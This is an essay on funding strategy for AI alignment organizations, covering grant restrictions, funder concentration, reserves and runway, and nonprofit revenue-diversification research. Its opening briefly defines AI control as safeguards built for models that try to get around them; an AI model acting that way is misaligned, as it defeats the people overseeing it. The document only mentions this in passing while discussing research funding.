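# How Alignment Organizations Can Fund Themselves So That They Are Free to Change Research Direction

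## What stands between an alignment organization and a new research agenda

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to notice when they pursue something else. An alignment organization is one outside the large AI companies that works mainly on this problem. For instance, Apollo Research develops tests of whether AI models are safe and aligned, and Redwood Research works on AI control, the design of safeguards meant to work even when a model tries to get around them. Each organization has a research agenda, which is the set of questions and methods it has committed its staff to. How it funds its work affects how easily it can change to a better agenda.

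The two large costs are people and computing power. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in the field, encourages its recipients to spend more on both. Resolution, an alignment organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, describes its spending in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It is hiring theorists, experimentalists and engineers at well above nonprofit and academic pay. It also plans to buy tokens (metered use of language models) to help with theoretical reasoning, and time on GPUs, the processors that run AI models, for small and medium-sized experiments.

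A change of agenda writes off part of this spending. Researchers who have spent three years learning to read the internal workings of neural networks cannot quickly become theorists, so some must retrain and others leave. Software for the old experiments is no longer useful, papers stay unfinished, and the organization has few results from the new direction at first, possibly until after its current grant ends. Yet there can be strong reasons to change, such as when a line of research fails or new models make its questions obsolete. Resolution lists evidence of why alignment is hard among the results it might produce, and an organization that found such evidence might well want to change direction.

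### One funder's share of the money

Most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's grantmakers last updated on November 1, 2026, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025. That is roughly 72% of the total for all funders with a 2025 figure in the digest's table, which is about $566 million. These figures are best guesses, because the table lists some money in two rows and omits private grants and governments. For 2026 the table implies a lower share, about 54% ($1 billion of an expected $1.85 billion), but it attributes $250 million of the remainder to the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of its AI safety grants by November.

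The share understates how much of the funding comes from a single fortune. Coefficient Giving's main backers are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who give largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program that began with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He also backs Lightcone Commons, a newer pool. An organization that wins grants from all three therefore still gets much of that money from one donor.

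That donor is unlikely to run out of money soon. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion already in Good Ventures. A more plausible risk is that a crash in AI valuations would hit several of the field's funders together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of both Moskovitz and Tallinn depends heavily on AI, but gives no portfolio figures.

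In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the grantmaker Coefficient Giving described itself and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and hoped that other funders would correct its blind spots. It added that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a grantee limits Good Ventures to about half of its budget, each dollar from a new donor lets it accept another from Good Ventures. The article was an appeal to donors, and it reports the mix of funding grantees want, which may differ from what they have. For a grantee that has not achieved that mix, Coefficient Giving is the dominant funder, meaning a funder whose exit would force the organization to shrink or close.

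### The legal obstacle

Both legal and practical obstacles can keep an organization on its old agenda. The legal obstacle is that a grant agreement may restrict money the organization has already received to the old work. The practical obstacle is that even an organization free to spend this year's money as it likes may expect the funder not to renew if it changes direction. Better wording in a grant agreement removes the legal obstacle but not the practical one.

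How much a grant restricts its recipient depends on the written agreement and on national law. Under the rules usual in the United States, the least restrictive kind is general support, also called unrestricted funding, which the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. The funder can ask for reports and can object if the money leaves the mission altogether, but has no claim when the recipient drops one research question for another. Open Philanthropy made a general support grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo Research, which has since changed its legal form. The three-sentence public notice gives the purpose as "general support" and describes Apollo's focus at the time as capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do), interpretability research and governance. Going by the notice, Apollo could have closed its interpretability work the next month and moved the salary money to other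 work, though the signed agreement would count for more in a dispute.

The recipient of a restricted grant may spend it only on the purpose named in the agreement. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI Alignment Research (Barrett and Viteri)* announces $153,820 for alignment research by a named professor and a named student. The stated purpose specifies the people and the field but not the method, so the two could presumably have changed their question within alignment. Stanford could not have given the money to another laboratory. A recipient that wants to go beyond the stated purpose has to ask the funder, which may refuse and, if the agreement provides for it, demand the unspent money back. State attorneys general can also enforce restrictions on charitable money.

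A grant's conditions can rule out a research topic without naming it. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI safety and science, caps overhead at 10% and requires recipients to release all funded work as open source, according to Manifund. A team that turned to research too hazardous to publish would break the open-source requirement. Resolution's grant has a base of $108 million, and a further $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. As Resolution announced them, these conditions don't mention a research direction, but Resolution might lose part of the $52 million if it turned to work that needed fewer people or less computing.

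Money that a funder has promised but not paid is even less secure. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation three days after announcing it, because of the recipient's public statements. The same person had already received an earlier, faster grant.

Under a contract, a client pays an organization to deliver specified work. If the organization doesn't deliver, the client can withhold payment or claim damages, so a team that wants to stop halfway must negotiate an end to the contract. The organization keeps any surplus after delivery. Contracts are one kind of earned income, which is money from selling goods or services. A company that buys a testing tool can insist that the tool work, but has no say in how the seller spends the profit. Only the profit is free for new research, because the rest of the price covers making and supporting the product.

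Gifts from individuals work like general support unless the donor specified a purpose or the organization raised the money for one. An appeal for money for interpretability research can restrict the gifts it brings in, even if nobody signed anything. Reserves are unrestricted savings, so no outside payer has a claim on them and only the board's duty to the mission limits their use. The unspent part of a restricted grant does not count as reserves, even though it adds to the bank balance.

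The recipient's legal form also imposes limits. A nonprofit has no owners and must spend what it takes in on its stated mission. A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that receives gifts and grants for a project that lacks charitable status, and is legally responsible for how the project spends them. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the public purpose named in its charter alongside shareholders' interests.

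A team under a fiscal sponsor needs consent from both the sponsor and the funder before it redirects a restricted grant. A public benefit corporation can sell shares, but general support is harder for it to get than for a charity, because US tax rules require a private foundation that makes a grant to a company to tie the money to a charitable purpose and collect reports on the spending. The outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small grants, cited friction over grants to individuals and for-profits as one reason for closing it in August 2026. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in firms that its policy grants might affect.

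### The practical obstacle

An organization with unrestricted general support still has to think about its next grant, and the funder may prefer some research directions to others. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which invited technical proposals until April 2025, Open Philanthropy named 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million. It starred eight areas as favourites, including control evaluations, which stress-test the systems that constrain and monitor AI models. It set a high bar for three others and encouraged applicants who were weighing several areas to avoid those. One of the three was new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, meaning wholly new ways to align AI systems far more capable than people.

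The same call offered several types of grant, including funding for single projects lasting six months to two years and general support for existing research nonprofits. An organization could therefore win money that was not legally tied to any topic, even though the competition ranked topics. Suppose it won on the strength of its control evaluations and concluded a year later that a new approach to superintelligence mattered more. A general-support agreement would not stop it from moving its staff, but when it next asked its dominant funder for money, it would have left a starred topic for one marked with a dagger.

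How much that should worry the organization is less clear. Open Philanthropy wrote that the list leaned toward areas its grant evaluators knew, that it expected to fund some work outside the list, and that its priorities would probably change. Those priorities may have changed since. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, became public in July 2026, about fifteen months after the call closed. Resolution's stated project, aligning superintelligence with theory and rigorous experiments, is arguably closer to the discouraged topic than to most of the starred ones. So a funder's published preferences are a poor guide to what it will fund two years later, and an organization that stays on an agenda only to please its funder may find that the funder's priorities have changed.

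Private signals from funders are not much easier to read. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from the charity 80,000 Hours, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, reports several grantmakers' stories of warning a grantee about poor performance and then finding the grantee shocked when the money stopped. A grantmaker can also choose the agenda by supporting the same team on a different project entirely, which the guide lists as an option alongside an unrestricted grant, money for only part of the applicant's work, and more money once the applicant reaches certain milestones.

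Funders can push organizations toward change as well as away from it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, had considered starting a fellowship but had not done so. According to 80,000 Hours, a suggestion and a grant from Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient Giving, persuaded it to go ahead. 80,000 Hours presents this as a success, and perhaps it was, but it also shows how much one grantmaker's opinion can influence another organization's plans. It is harder to find evidence of organizations quietly dropping changes they wanted to make, because grant notices and calls for proposals do not record plans that organizations were afraid to propose.

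The length of a grant affects an organization's freedom to change direction as much as its terms do. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that its staff had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. An organization that changes direction early in a three-year grant has time to produce results before it seeks renewal, but one that changes with six months left would have to seek renewal based on a plan.

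### Four questions to ask of any source of money

1. **Can the organization redirect the money?** This is the legal obstacle, and the answer lies in the agreement, including any conditions on later payments.
2. **How long does the organization last if the payer leaves?** The answer is its runway, the time it can keep operating on its reserves and the income it can still count on. A long runway does not make renewal likelier, but it gives the new agenda time to show results.
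3. **What does the payer want?** A donor may want a particular theory of AI risk to prevail, and an AI company may want a favourable test of its model. Either wish can create a conflict of interest, a situation in which income gives the organization a reason to choose topics or report findings that suit the payer.
4. **How much staff time does the source take?** Raising or earning money distracts people from research, and small sums can distract them more than large ones. The first round of grantmaking.ai, a program housed under Manifund, drew 581 applications and paid 33 of them, at an average of about $30,000. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed $160 million in six weeks. With a gap like that, an organization can drift into depending on one funder simply by being careful with its researchers' time.

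## What theory predicts about diversified income

An organization that depends on one funder gives that funder power over it, even if the funder never asks for anything. The standard account of this power is resource dependence theory. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) set it out as a general theory of how outside organizations constrain the ones they supply. The theory starts from a definition by the sociologist Richard Emerson, which *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) summarizes: A has power over B when A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A.

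### Where a payer's power comes from

An organization depends more on a payer when the resource is more important, the payer has more discretion over it and there are fewer alternatives, according to Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*. Importance includes both size, meaning the payer's share of everything the organization takes in, and criticality, meaning whether the organization could carry on without the resource. A resource can be critical without being large. For example, a company might let a third-party evaluator, an outside organization that tests AI companies' models, test an unreleased model for free. The company supplies none of the evaluator's income, but the evaluator can't run the test without that access. A list of income shares leaves out such non-monetary help, which is called in-kind support.

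Discretion is the payer's freedom to withhold what an organization needs. Jaquette gives the example of electricity, which every organization needs but a power company cannot simply refuse to sell. A foundation has more discretion because it can refuse to renew a grant for almost any reason, though it has less while a signed multi-year grant is still running.

The obvious remedy is to find other sources of income. Davis and Cobb rank this as less constraining than the theory's other tactics, which include alliances, board seats for the supplier, and merger. An alignment organization that gave its main funder a board seat might secure the money, but it would also give the funder a vote on its research agenda. Emerson's theory also allows the weaker party to need less, for instance by choosing research that takes fewer GPUs, or to make the stronger party need it more. A grantmaker that wants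 alignment research depends in turn on a limited number of competent teams. Resolution got its $160 million in six weeks, which suggests that a strong team has some bargaining power.

Dependence also affects who has influence inside the organization. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) explains that Pfeffer and Salancik expected power to go to whichever internal group copes best with the most pressing outside dependence. In an alignment organization, that would be the team whose work the dominant funder likes. Its leaders would have more say over hiring and what to do next, so the old agenda could become harder to drop even if the funder never expressed an opinion about it.

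Pfeffer and Salancik assumed that managers want their organization to survive and keep its autonomy. A board that would rather close than continue research it no longer believed in would not fit the theory well. The original analyses of mergers and shared directors also compared whole industries, and Davis and Cobb point out that a pattern across industries need not hold for single firms. Wry and colleagues reviewed 1,772 articles citing Pfeffer and Salancik's book and found only 88 that tested its arguments. The tests mostly supported the theory, but they mainly concerned companies' mergers, alliances and boards, which are very different from a choice between interpretability and control research.

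### Sources that fail together

An organization with more payers depends less on each one, but its whole budget is safer only if they don't all leave at once. This condition comes from portfolio theory, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952 for investors. According to *Managing Risk and Growth of Nonprofit Revenue* (Denison, Yan and Butler, 2019), he assumed that investors want a high expected return and dislike variance, the scatter of returns around their average. Kingma adapted the idea to nonprofits in 1993. *Risk and diversification of nonprofit revenue portfolios* (Qu, 2019) describes his model, in which a manager looks for the mix of income with the smallest unpredictable changes for a given expected revenue. To find it, the manager has to estimate how much each source grows, how much it varies, and how far the sources rise and fall together.

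The arithmetic is easiest with equal sources. Suppose an organization has n of them, each with a typical yearly swing (standard deviation) of σ, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the sources are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. The variance of total income is then

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

As n grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the second, which reflects what the sources have in common. If σ is 20%, five unrelated sources reduce the swing in total income to about 9%. Five sources with a correlation of 0.8 reduce it only to about 18%, and adding more with the same correlation would barely lower it further. If the correlation is 1, the swing stays at 20% however many sources there are.

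Alignment funders might all stop paying at once because AI valuations crashed, or because they had all liked an agenda that the organization then dropped. A manager can learn something about the valuation risk by looking at what the funders own. The risk from a change of agenda is harder to estimate, since an organization that has never changed its agenda has no accounts showing how a change affects its income. It would have to ask its funders what they think they are paying for, and they may be too polite to answer candidly.

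Grants also fit the theory's assumptions poorly. Qu (2016), in *Two Essays on Nonprofit Finance*, lists these assumptions as rational investors, efficient markets, portfolios chosen by mean and variance, and expected returns that depend on risk alone. A nonprofit cannot buy more of a foundation's funding on a market, as an investor can buy more shares. An investor's choice of shares normally has no effect on how the companies perform, whereas a nonprofit's choice of research can decide whether a funder pays. Shares also cost little to hold, while Nonprofit Quarterly's *Beyond Sustainability* points out that each line of business requires a system to support it. Denison and colleagues cite earlier work in which concentrated income is associated with lower administrative and fundraising costs. Diversification therefore costs a nonprofit money even when it succeeds.

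### How long the money lasts

Portfolio theory describes how much income varies around its average. An organization that changes its agenda needs to know, more specifically, how many months it has to win new support before its money runs out.

Let C be its annual costs, and suppose its income was also C before the change. Let R be its reserves and s the share of income it loses by changing. Its income falls to (1 − s)C while its costs stay at C, so it draws sC a year from reserves. The reserves last

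R/(sC) years.

Here is the result for an organization that spends $6 million a year:

| Reserves | Share of income lost | Yearly shortfall | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3M | 60% | $3.6M | 10 months |
| $3M | 30% | $1.8M | 20 months |
| $6M | 60% | $3.6M | 20 months |
| $3M | 100% | $6M | 6 months |

Doubling the reserves extends the runway as much as halving the loss of income. The organization in the top row can reach 20 months by saving another $3 million, or by finding payers who care less about the old agenda, so that a change costs it 30% of its income instead of 60%. Saving 10% of its budget every year, it would need five years to collect $3 million. In the bottom row, every donor leaves because all of them liked the old agenda. The runway is then R/C, or six months, regardless of how many donors the organization had.

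For simplicity, the formula assumes that costs stay fixed, the lost income stops at once, and no new funders arrive. If the organization in the top row cut its costs by 20%, its shortfall would drop to $2.4 million and its runway would grow to 15 months. If it spent $600,000 on retraining staff and rebuilding software, its runway would shrink from ten months to eight. Existing commitments matter even more. If the departing funders have already promised general support for another year, the shortfall starts a year later and the runway grows from ten months to 22. A year left on a restricted grant is worth much less, because it pays only for the old work.

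The hardest number to know is s, because an organization can read R and C from its accounts but can learn s only by changing research direction.

### What the concentration index leaves out

The usual measure of income diversification is revenue concentration, or the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each payer's share of income. It is 1 for a single payer, 0.20 for five equal payers (5 × 0.04), and 0.44 for three payers with shares of 60%, 20% and 20% (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04). Squaring gives the biggest payers extra weight, which is reasonable if the worry is that one of them might leave.

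The index can misrank organizations by their freedom to change research direction, because it measures only funders' shares of income, not what they want. Suppose two organizations each raise and spend $6 million a year, hold $3 million in reserves, and drop interpretability. One has five equal donors, all of whom gave because they believed in interpretability. It loses all its income, and its reserves last six months. The other has one funder that provides 60% of its income and doesn't mind which agenda it follows, and two donors that provide 20% each, do mind, and leave. It loses 40% of its income, and its reserves last 15 months, although its index was more than twice as high.

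If any funder has a 30% chance of leaving after a change of agenda, an organization with one funder has a 30% chance of losing all its income. An organization with five equal funders who decide independently also loses 30% of its income on average, but the chance that all five leave is about 0.2%. The chance that four or more leave is about 3%, so the organization has about a 97% chance of having at least ten months before its money runs out. However, its chance of keeping every funder is only about 17%, compared with 70% for the organization with one funder. If the five funders have identical tastes and leave or stay as a group, the odds are the same as with a single funder, even though the index is still 0.20.

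The index also depends on what counts as a payer. Researchers who work from US tax returns often compute it over kinds of income, such as contributions, government grants and commercial revenue, so an organization funded by a single foundation and one funded by a thousand small donors can both score close to 1. Counting grantmakers by name can make income in this field look more diversified than it is, because Moskovitz's money reaches recipients through several of them.

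### Paid work and attention

When an organization diversifies its income by selling services, its staff have to divide their time between paid work and research. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. It uses the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores as an example. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and to drill the basic skills that the tests covered.

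In the model, a worker spends effort t₁ on a task that the employer cannot measure and t₂ on one that it can. How much the worker minds the effort depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The employer sees a noisy signal of t₂ and pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of the signal. Up to a certain total, the worker doesn't mind working and will split the effort however the employer asks. The job has no value without the unmeasured task, however much of the measured task the worker does.

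Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best value of α is then zero. If α is positive, an extra hour of work earns money only if it is spent on the measured task, so the worker abandons the essential one. Under a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and does what the employer asks. The result holds even for a worker who does not mind risk.

For an alignment organization, the measured task might be a contract to run safety tests on a company's model, with a delivery date, an invoice, and a client who accepts or rejects the work. The unmeasured task might be spending half a year working out whether those tests detect anything that matters. If managers give raises or extra posts to the teams that bring in contracts, staff will drift toward contracts even if the client never interferes with the research. Paying everyone a flat salary reduces this drift but probably doesn't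 eliminate it, because deadlines and the prospect of an angry client have much the same effect as α.

The model also suggests two defences. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one person's job and the rest in another's, which here would mean a separate contracts team. They also found that employers should limit outside activities most strictly where the main work is hardest to measure. Here, that could mean capping the hours researchers spend on contracts.

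This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that spending an hour on one task makes it harder to spend an hour on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered tasks that make each other easier, and found that the case for rewarding the measured task is then stronger. Testing a company's newest model might teach researchers how such models fail, and so help with research they would have done anyway. Whether that benefit outweighs the lost hours is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by contract.

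Managers' attention is easy to leave out of the accounts. *Should nonprofits seek profits?* describes a youth organization that sold salad dressing for $3.50 a bottle, believing each bottle cost $3.15 to make. With unused ingredients and managers' salaries included, each bottle cost $90.

### Commercial income and an organization's goals

In the multitask model, the employer's goals stay the same and only the worker's effort changes. *To Profit or Not to Profit* (Weisbrod 1998) raises a deeper concern that nonprofits come to resemble private firms as they rely more on sales. Fees can price out the people a nonprofit exists to serve, and side businesses can draw it away from its central mission. *The Pitfalls of Profits* (Weisbrod 2004), published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, uses the YMCA as an example. By 2001 the YMCA had revenues of $4.1 billion and was the largest American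 nonprofit by earned income, and it had expanded into affluent neighbourhoods where private gyms could also make money. The YMCA replied in the same article that its mission covers people of all incomes and that its upscale branches often subsidize memberships for poor families.

The example is hard to interpret because a nonprofit can behave more commercially without changing its goals. One that cared only about poor families might still open a profitable gym in a rich suburb to pay for a free one elsewhere. To tell whether the goals had changed, an outsider would have to check whether the surplus was spent on the mission. A response to Weisbrod, also in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, shared his basic concerns but left open whether such cross-subsidies work. For an alignment organization, the equivalent check is whether profit from products pays for research that no customer wants.

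Anderson (2005), in *Mission-Driven Social Enterprise*, replied to Weisbrod by defending ventures that integrate income with the mission. She recounts his case of the American Medical Association, which paid more than $11 million in legal settlements and lost members and executives because of a 1997 licensing deal with Sunbeam Products. Selling safety tests would be closer to an alignment organization's mission than licensing its name to a manufacturer was to the AMA's, and would probably distract the organization less. But income tied to the mission can make it harder to change research direction. An organization that sells a tool for monitoring AI models has a financial reason to keep believing that monitoring is the right approach, which it would not have if it sold accounting software instead.

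### Several payers, several vetoes

Having more funders can also restrict an organization directly. Pfeffer and Salancik stressed that outside demands conflict and that "response to the demands of one group constrains the organization in its ..." (quoted in Wry and colleagues). An organization funded entirely by restricted grants from ten funders needs permission from all ten to move all its staff to a new agenda. If each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is about 11%.

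That number usually overstates the problem, because an organization with reserves can absorb most refusals. One refusal out of ten costs the $6 million organization at most 10% of its income, and its $3 million in reserves would cover that loss for five years. A payer has a real veto only if the organization cannot go ahead without its money. This can happen when several grants share the salary of one key researcher, or when they jointly pay for equipment that the new agenda needs. It also happens when the organization has no reserves, because even a 10% donor can then force immediate cuts.

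The time that ten funders take up is harder to get rid of. Ten one-year grants mean thirty renewals in three years, while a single three-year grant means one. The single grant can also leave the organization freer to change direction if it is general support and the ten are restricted. The organization could then change direction in the third month without asking anyone and have 33 months to produce results before the money ends. If the funder then left, $3 million in reserves would add another six months. Under the ten restricted grants, the organization would have to wait until each grant ended or its funder consented.

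The case for the patient funder assumes that it stays patient and that the organization believes it will. A research director who worries about renewal from the first year will avoid unpopular changes from then on, whatever the agreement allows. Resource dependence theory gives some reason to expect this, since a funder is most important and hardest to replace when it pays for everything. Wry and colleagues also cite a study by Beckman and others, which found that companies were more likely to deepen ties with crucial suppliers when their whole industry faced the same constraint, and to look for new partners when only they faced it. If alignment organizations behave the same way, sharing a dependence on one funder would lead them to strengthen their ties to it.

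Having several payers with different demands can sometimes give an organization more freedom. *Resource Dependence Theory Part II*, another set of lecture notes on Pfeffer and Salancik, lists the tactic of refusing one payer's demand because it would violate another's. For example, an evaluator whose government contract required it to publish its findings could cite that requirement to refuse an AI company that wanted them kept private. The tactic wouldn't help an organization change research direction if all its funders wanted it to keep the old agenda.

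## What statistical studies and surveys of nonprofits found

Researchers have spent decades using tax filings and accounts to test theoretical arguments for and against nonprofits diversifying their income. These studies measure whether income is steady, whether it grows, and whether the organization survives, because accounts record those outcomes. Almost none of them measure whether an organization can drop one line of work for another. Surveys of nonprofits that received large gifts without conditions are somewhat more relevant to that question, since they asked leaders what the money allowed them to do.

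### Steadier income and faster growth

The best-known result in favour of diversification is from Carroll and Stater's *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (2009). Using US tax filings, they found that nonprofits can make their revenue less volatile by diversifying, particularly if they rely about equally on earned income, investments and contributions.

An organization may get much of the benefit without going that far. Ruvinsky's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket* quotes William Foster of the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan, who read Carroll and Stater's results as showing that "the first 5 or 10 percent of diversification matter the most." A simple calculation supports this. If two unrelated sources have equal percentage swings, getting 10% of income from the second reduces the swing in total income by about 9%. An even split moves five times as much income to the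 second source but reduces the swing by 29%, only about three times as much.

But this applies to ordinary fluctuations in income. Suppose an alignment organization gets 90% of its income from one funder, and that funder leaves after the organization changes its research agenda. With six months of costs in reserve and the remaining 10% of its income, the organization could operate for less than seven months.

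In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, Foster and Fine (2007) looked for US nonprofits founded since 1970, excluding hospitals and colleges, that had reached $50 million in annual revenue by 2003. They found 144, out of more than 200,000 nonprofits founded in that period. Of the 110 with solid financial data, about 90% had a single dominant type of funding, which on average supplied just over 90% of their money. Government was the dominant source for 40%, service fees for 33% and companies, mostly giving goods, for 19%. Foundations were the dominant source for only two, one of which was a laboratory, the Stowers Institute for Medical Research, with nearly 300 employees.

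An organization can rely on one type of funder without relying on a single funder. When Population Services International, a health charity, had revenues of about $4 million, more than 90% came from the US Agency for International Development. By the time its revenues passed $200 million, it still got most of its money from governments, but these now included Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Youth Villages, which serves troubled children, got more than 90% of its funding from state contracts, spread over several departments and states. Both organizations reduced the risk from losing any one funder without having to learn a new way of raising money.

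The study covers only organizations that grew. Many others may have relied on one type of funder and closed when the money stopped, and they would not appear in the sample. The shares are also old, and the article's web edition (Foster and Perreault, 2007) refers readers to Bridgespan's 2024 follow-up, *Funding Strategies of Large US Nonprofits*, for more recent research.

*Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (Chikoto and Neely, 2014) used US tax data from 1998 to 2003 to test the claim that concentrating revenue helps nonprofits grow. It found that organizations that concentrated their revenue increased their total revenue, and concluded that the findings "refute the mythology of revenue diversification."

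The link between concentration and growth is hard to interpret because growth can cause concentration. An organization that receives $1 million a year from each of four payers has a revenue concentration of 0.25. If one payer adds another $4 million, total revenue doubles and concentration rises to about 0.44. A researcher would see concentration and growth together, even though the organization had not chosen to concentrate its revenue. Resolution's grant would produce the same pattern in the data.

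### Why the results conflict

Carroll and Stater's result and Chikoto and Neely's can both be right, because steady income and growing income are different outcomes. An organization that focuses entirely on one kind of funder might grow faster on average but have worse bad years. Portfolio theory predicts this tradeoff, but *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* reports that nonprofits should not assume it.

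Results for financial health more broadly are just as mixed. *Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa?* (Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues, 2017) found that organizations with four or more types of revenue had an 87% lower probability of being financially vulnerable than those with one. Diversification probably doesn't account for all of this very large difference, because well-managed organizations find it easier to attract several kinds of funder. The study controlled for organizational characteristics, but good management is hard to measure.

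*Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* found the opposite, that diversification harmed financial health, using data on 11,335 US emergency nonprofits from 2003 to 2020. It compares changes within each organization over time and uses earlier values to limit the bias that arises because organizations choose their own income mix. This handles that bias better than a single survey can, but emergency nonprofits are unusual. Their needs and donations can both jump after a disaster, which seldom happens to alignment research groups.

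Some studies find that diversifying revenue improves a nonprofit's financial health, some find that it makes no difference, and some find that it does harm. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager reviewed the whole literature for a 2019 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, and they explain these disagreements in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*. Researchers have used "financial health" to mean revenue, revenue growth, volatility, assets, operating margin, fundraising costs, spending on programs, and survival, and they have studied different kinds of nonprofits in different places with different methods. Hung and Hager judge the arguments for and against diversification to be about even, and advise managers to study their own case. Lu, Lin and Wang, who published another meta-analysis the same year, also noted good theoretical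 arguments on both sides.

One of Hung and Hager's arguments against diversifying is crowding out, where one source of income discourages another. In their example, a museum visitor buys a book in the gift shop, feels that he has done his part, and ignores the next appeal, so the museum makes $15 on the book but loses a $150 donation. An alignment organization that announced a large contract with an AI company might discourage its donors in the same way.

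Nonprofit Quarterly's *Truth or Consequences* reports that a nonprofit's main source of revenue predicted its profitability better than the number and diversity of its sources did. Some diversity helped, but too much could lower profits. Few of the organizations in the sample had three or more lines of business.

For an organization that wants to change direction, the most serious gap in the statistics is that the concentration index ignores restrictions on money. A government contract and an unrestricted grant of the same size affect the index equally. Hung and Hager treat autonomy as a possible benefit of diversification, but they say it depends on the restrictions attached to each kind of revenue, and they leave open whether answering to many funders is better than answering to one.

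A small amount of unrestricted money can matter more than its share of income suggests. In Foster and Fine's study, the Metropolitan Boston Housing Partnership got less than 1% of its funding from unrestricted foundation and corporate donations. Its director valued those donations because they paid for prevention work that government programs did not cover. At $100 million in revenue, 1% is $1 million, so an alignment organization with less revenue would need a larger share to do the same.

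Foster and Fine also have some direct evidence on freedom, though not a statistic. Most of the nonprofits they studied reported that their dominant source of funding restricted their programs or operations. When federal testing objectives narrowed what schools wanted from reading instruction, the education nonprofit Success for All had to modify its programs. Some organizations gave up money to keep their missions unchanged.

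Population Services International accepted some of these restrictions. Its staff called work outside the mission "mush" and inefficient work within the mission "yuck", and its leadership tracked what percentage of the organization's work fell into these two categories. A research organization could similarly record how many hours its researchers spend on projects they would drop if the payer had no opinion. Its board would learn more about the organization's freedom from that number than from the concentration index.

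### Downturns and reserves

In the financial data, recessions most closely resemble the sudden loss of income that a change of research agenda might cause. Diversification steadies nonprofits' income in normal years, but the effect shrinks in a downturn, as portfolio theory predicts when many payers cut back at once. Among New Jersey nonprofits in 2008–2011, those with more diversified income reported more fiscal stress. Diversifying might have strained them, or organizations already in trouble might have looked for new sources of money. Over longer periods, US nonprofits with more diversified income have been less likely to close.

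Reserves help whether one payer cuts back or several do, but many nonprofits struggle to build them. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) quotes a leader whose organization built three months of reserves for the first time in its 50-year history, and only because it received an unusually large gift.

### Large gifts without conditions

That gift came from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, who gave more than $19 billion to more than 2,000 organizations in five years. The money was unrestricted, had no spending deadline, and required little or no reporting. Many recipients did not know that Scott's team was considering them until the gift arrived. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a nonprofit that studies donors, surveyed the recipients three times.

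In CEP's first survey, 277 of more than 700 organizations replied, according to Fortune (2022). Nearly 90% of those who replied had never received a larger unrestricted donation, and 73% were hiring more staff or planning other spending on staff. The second survey went to 1,545 recipients, who reported few problems, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded, Study Finds* (2023). The third survey, in June 2024, got replies from 813 of 1,894 organizations (43%).

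The organizations in the third survey were about the size of a large alignment organization. The median had 50 staff and a budget of about $7 million, and had received $5 million, equal to 77% of its budget for the previous year. Most of them delivered services, though, and only 8% described themselves as research organizations. They used the money, or planned to use it, in many ways:

| Use of the gift | Share of respondents |
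|---|---|
| Improve existing programs | 62% |
| Start new programs | 61% |
| Build financial reserves | 56% |
| Create a fund for special opportunities | 45% |
| Innovate or take risks in programs | 45% |
| Cover gaps in revenue | 40% |
| Plan strategy | 36% |
| Contribute to an endowment | 23% |

Recipients spent the money slowly. By the middle of 2024, the median organization that had received its gift in 2020 had spent 60% of it, and 15% of all respondents had spent everything. About two thirds had hired staff with the money, but the median number of new positions was two.

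About half of the leaders said the gift let them take risks they would not have considered before. This is the surveys' closest measure of freedom to change direction. But the most common risk was a new program, which an organization can add without giving up an old one. CEP gave no figure for programs that recipients closed.

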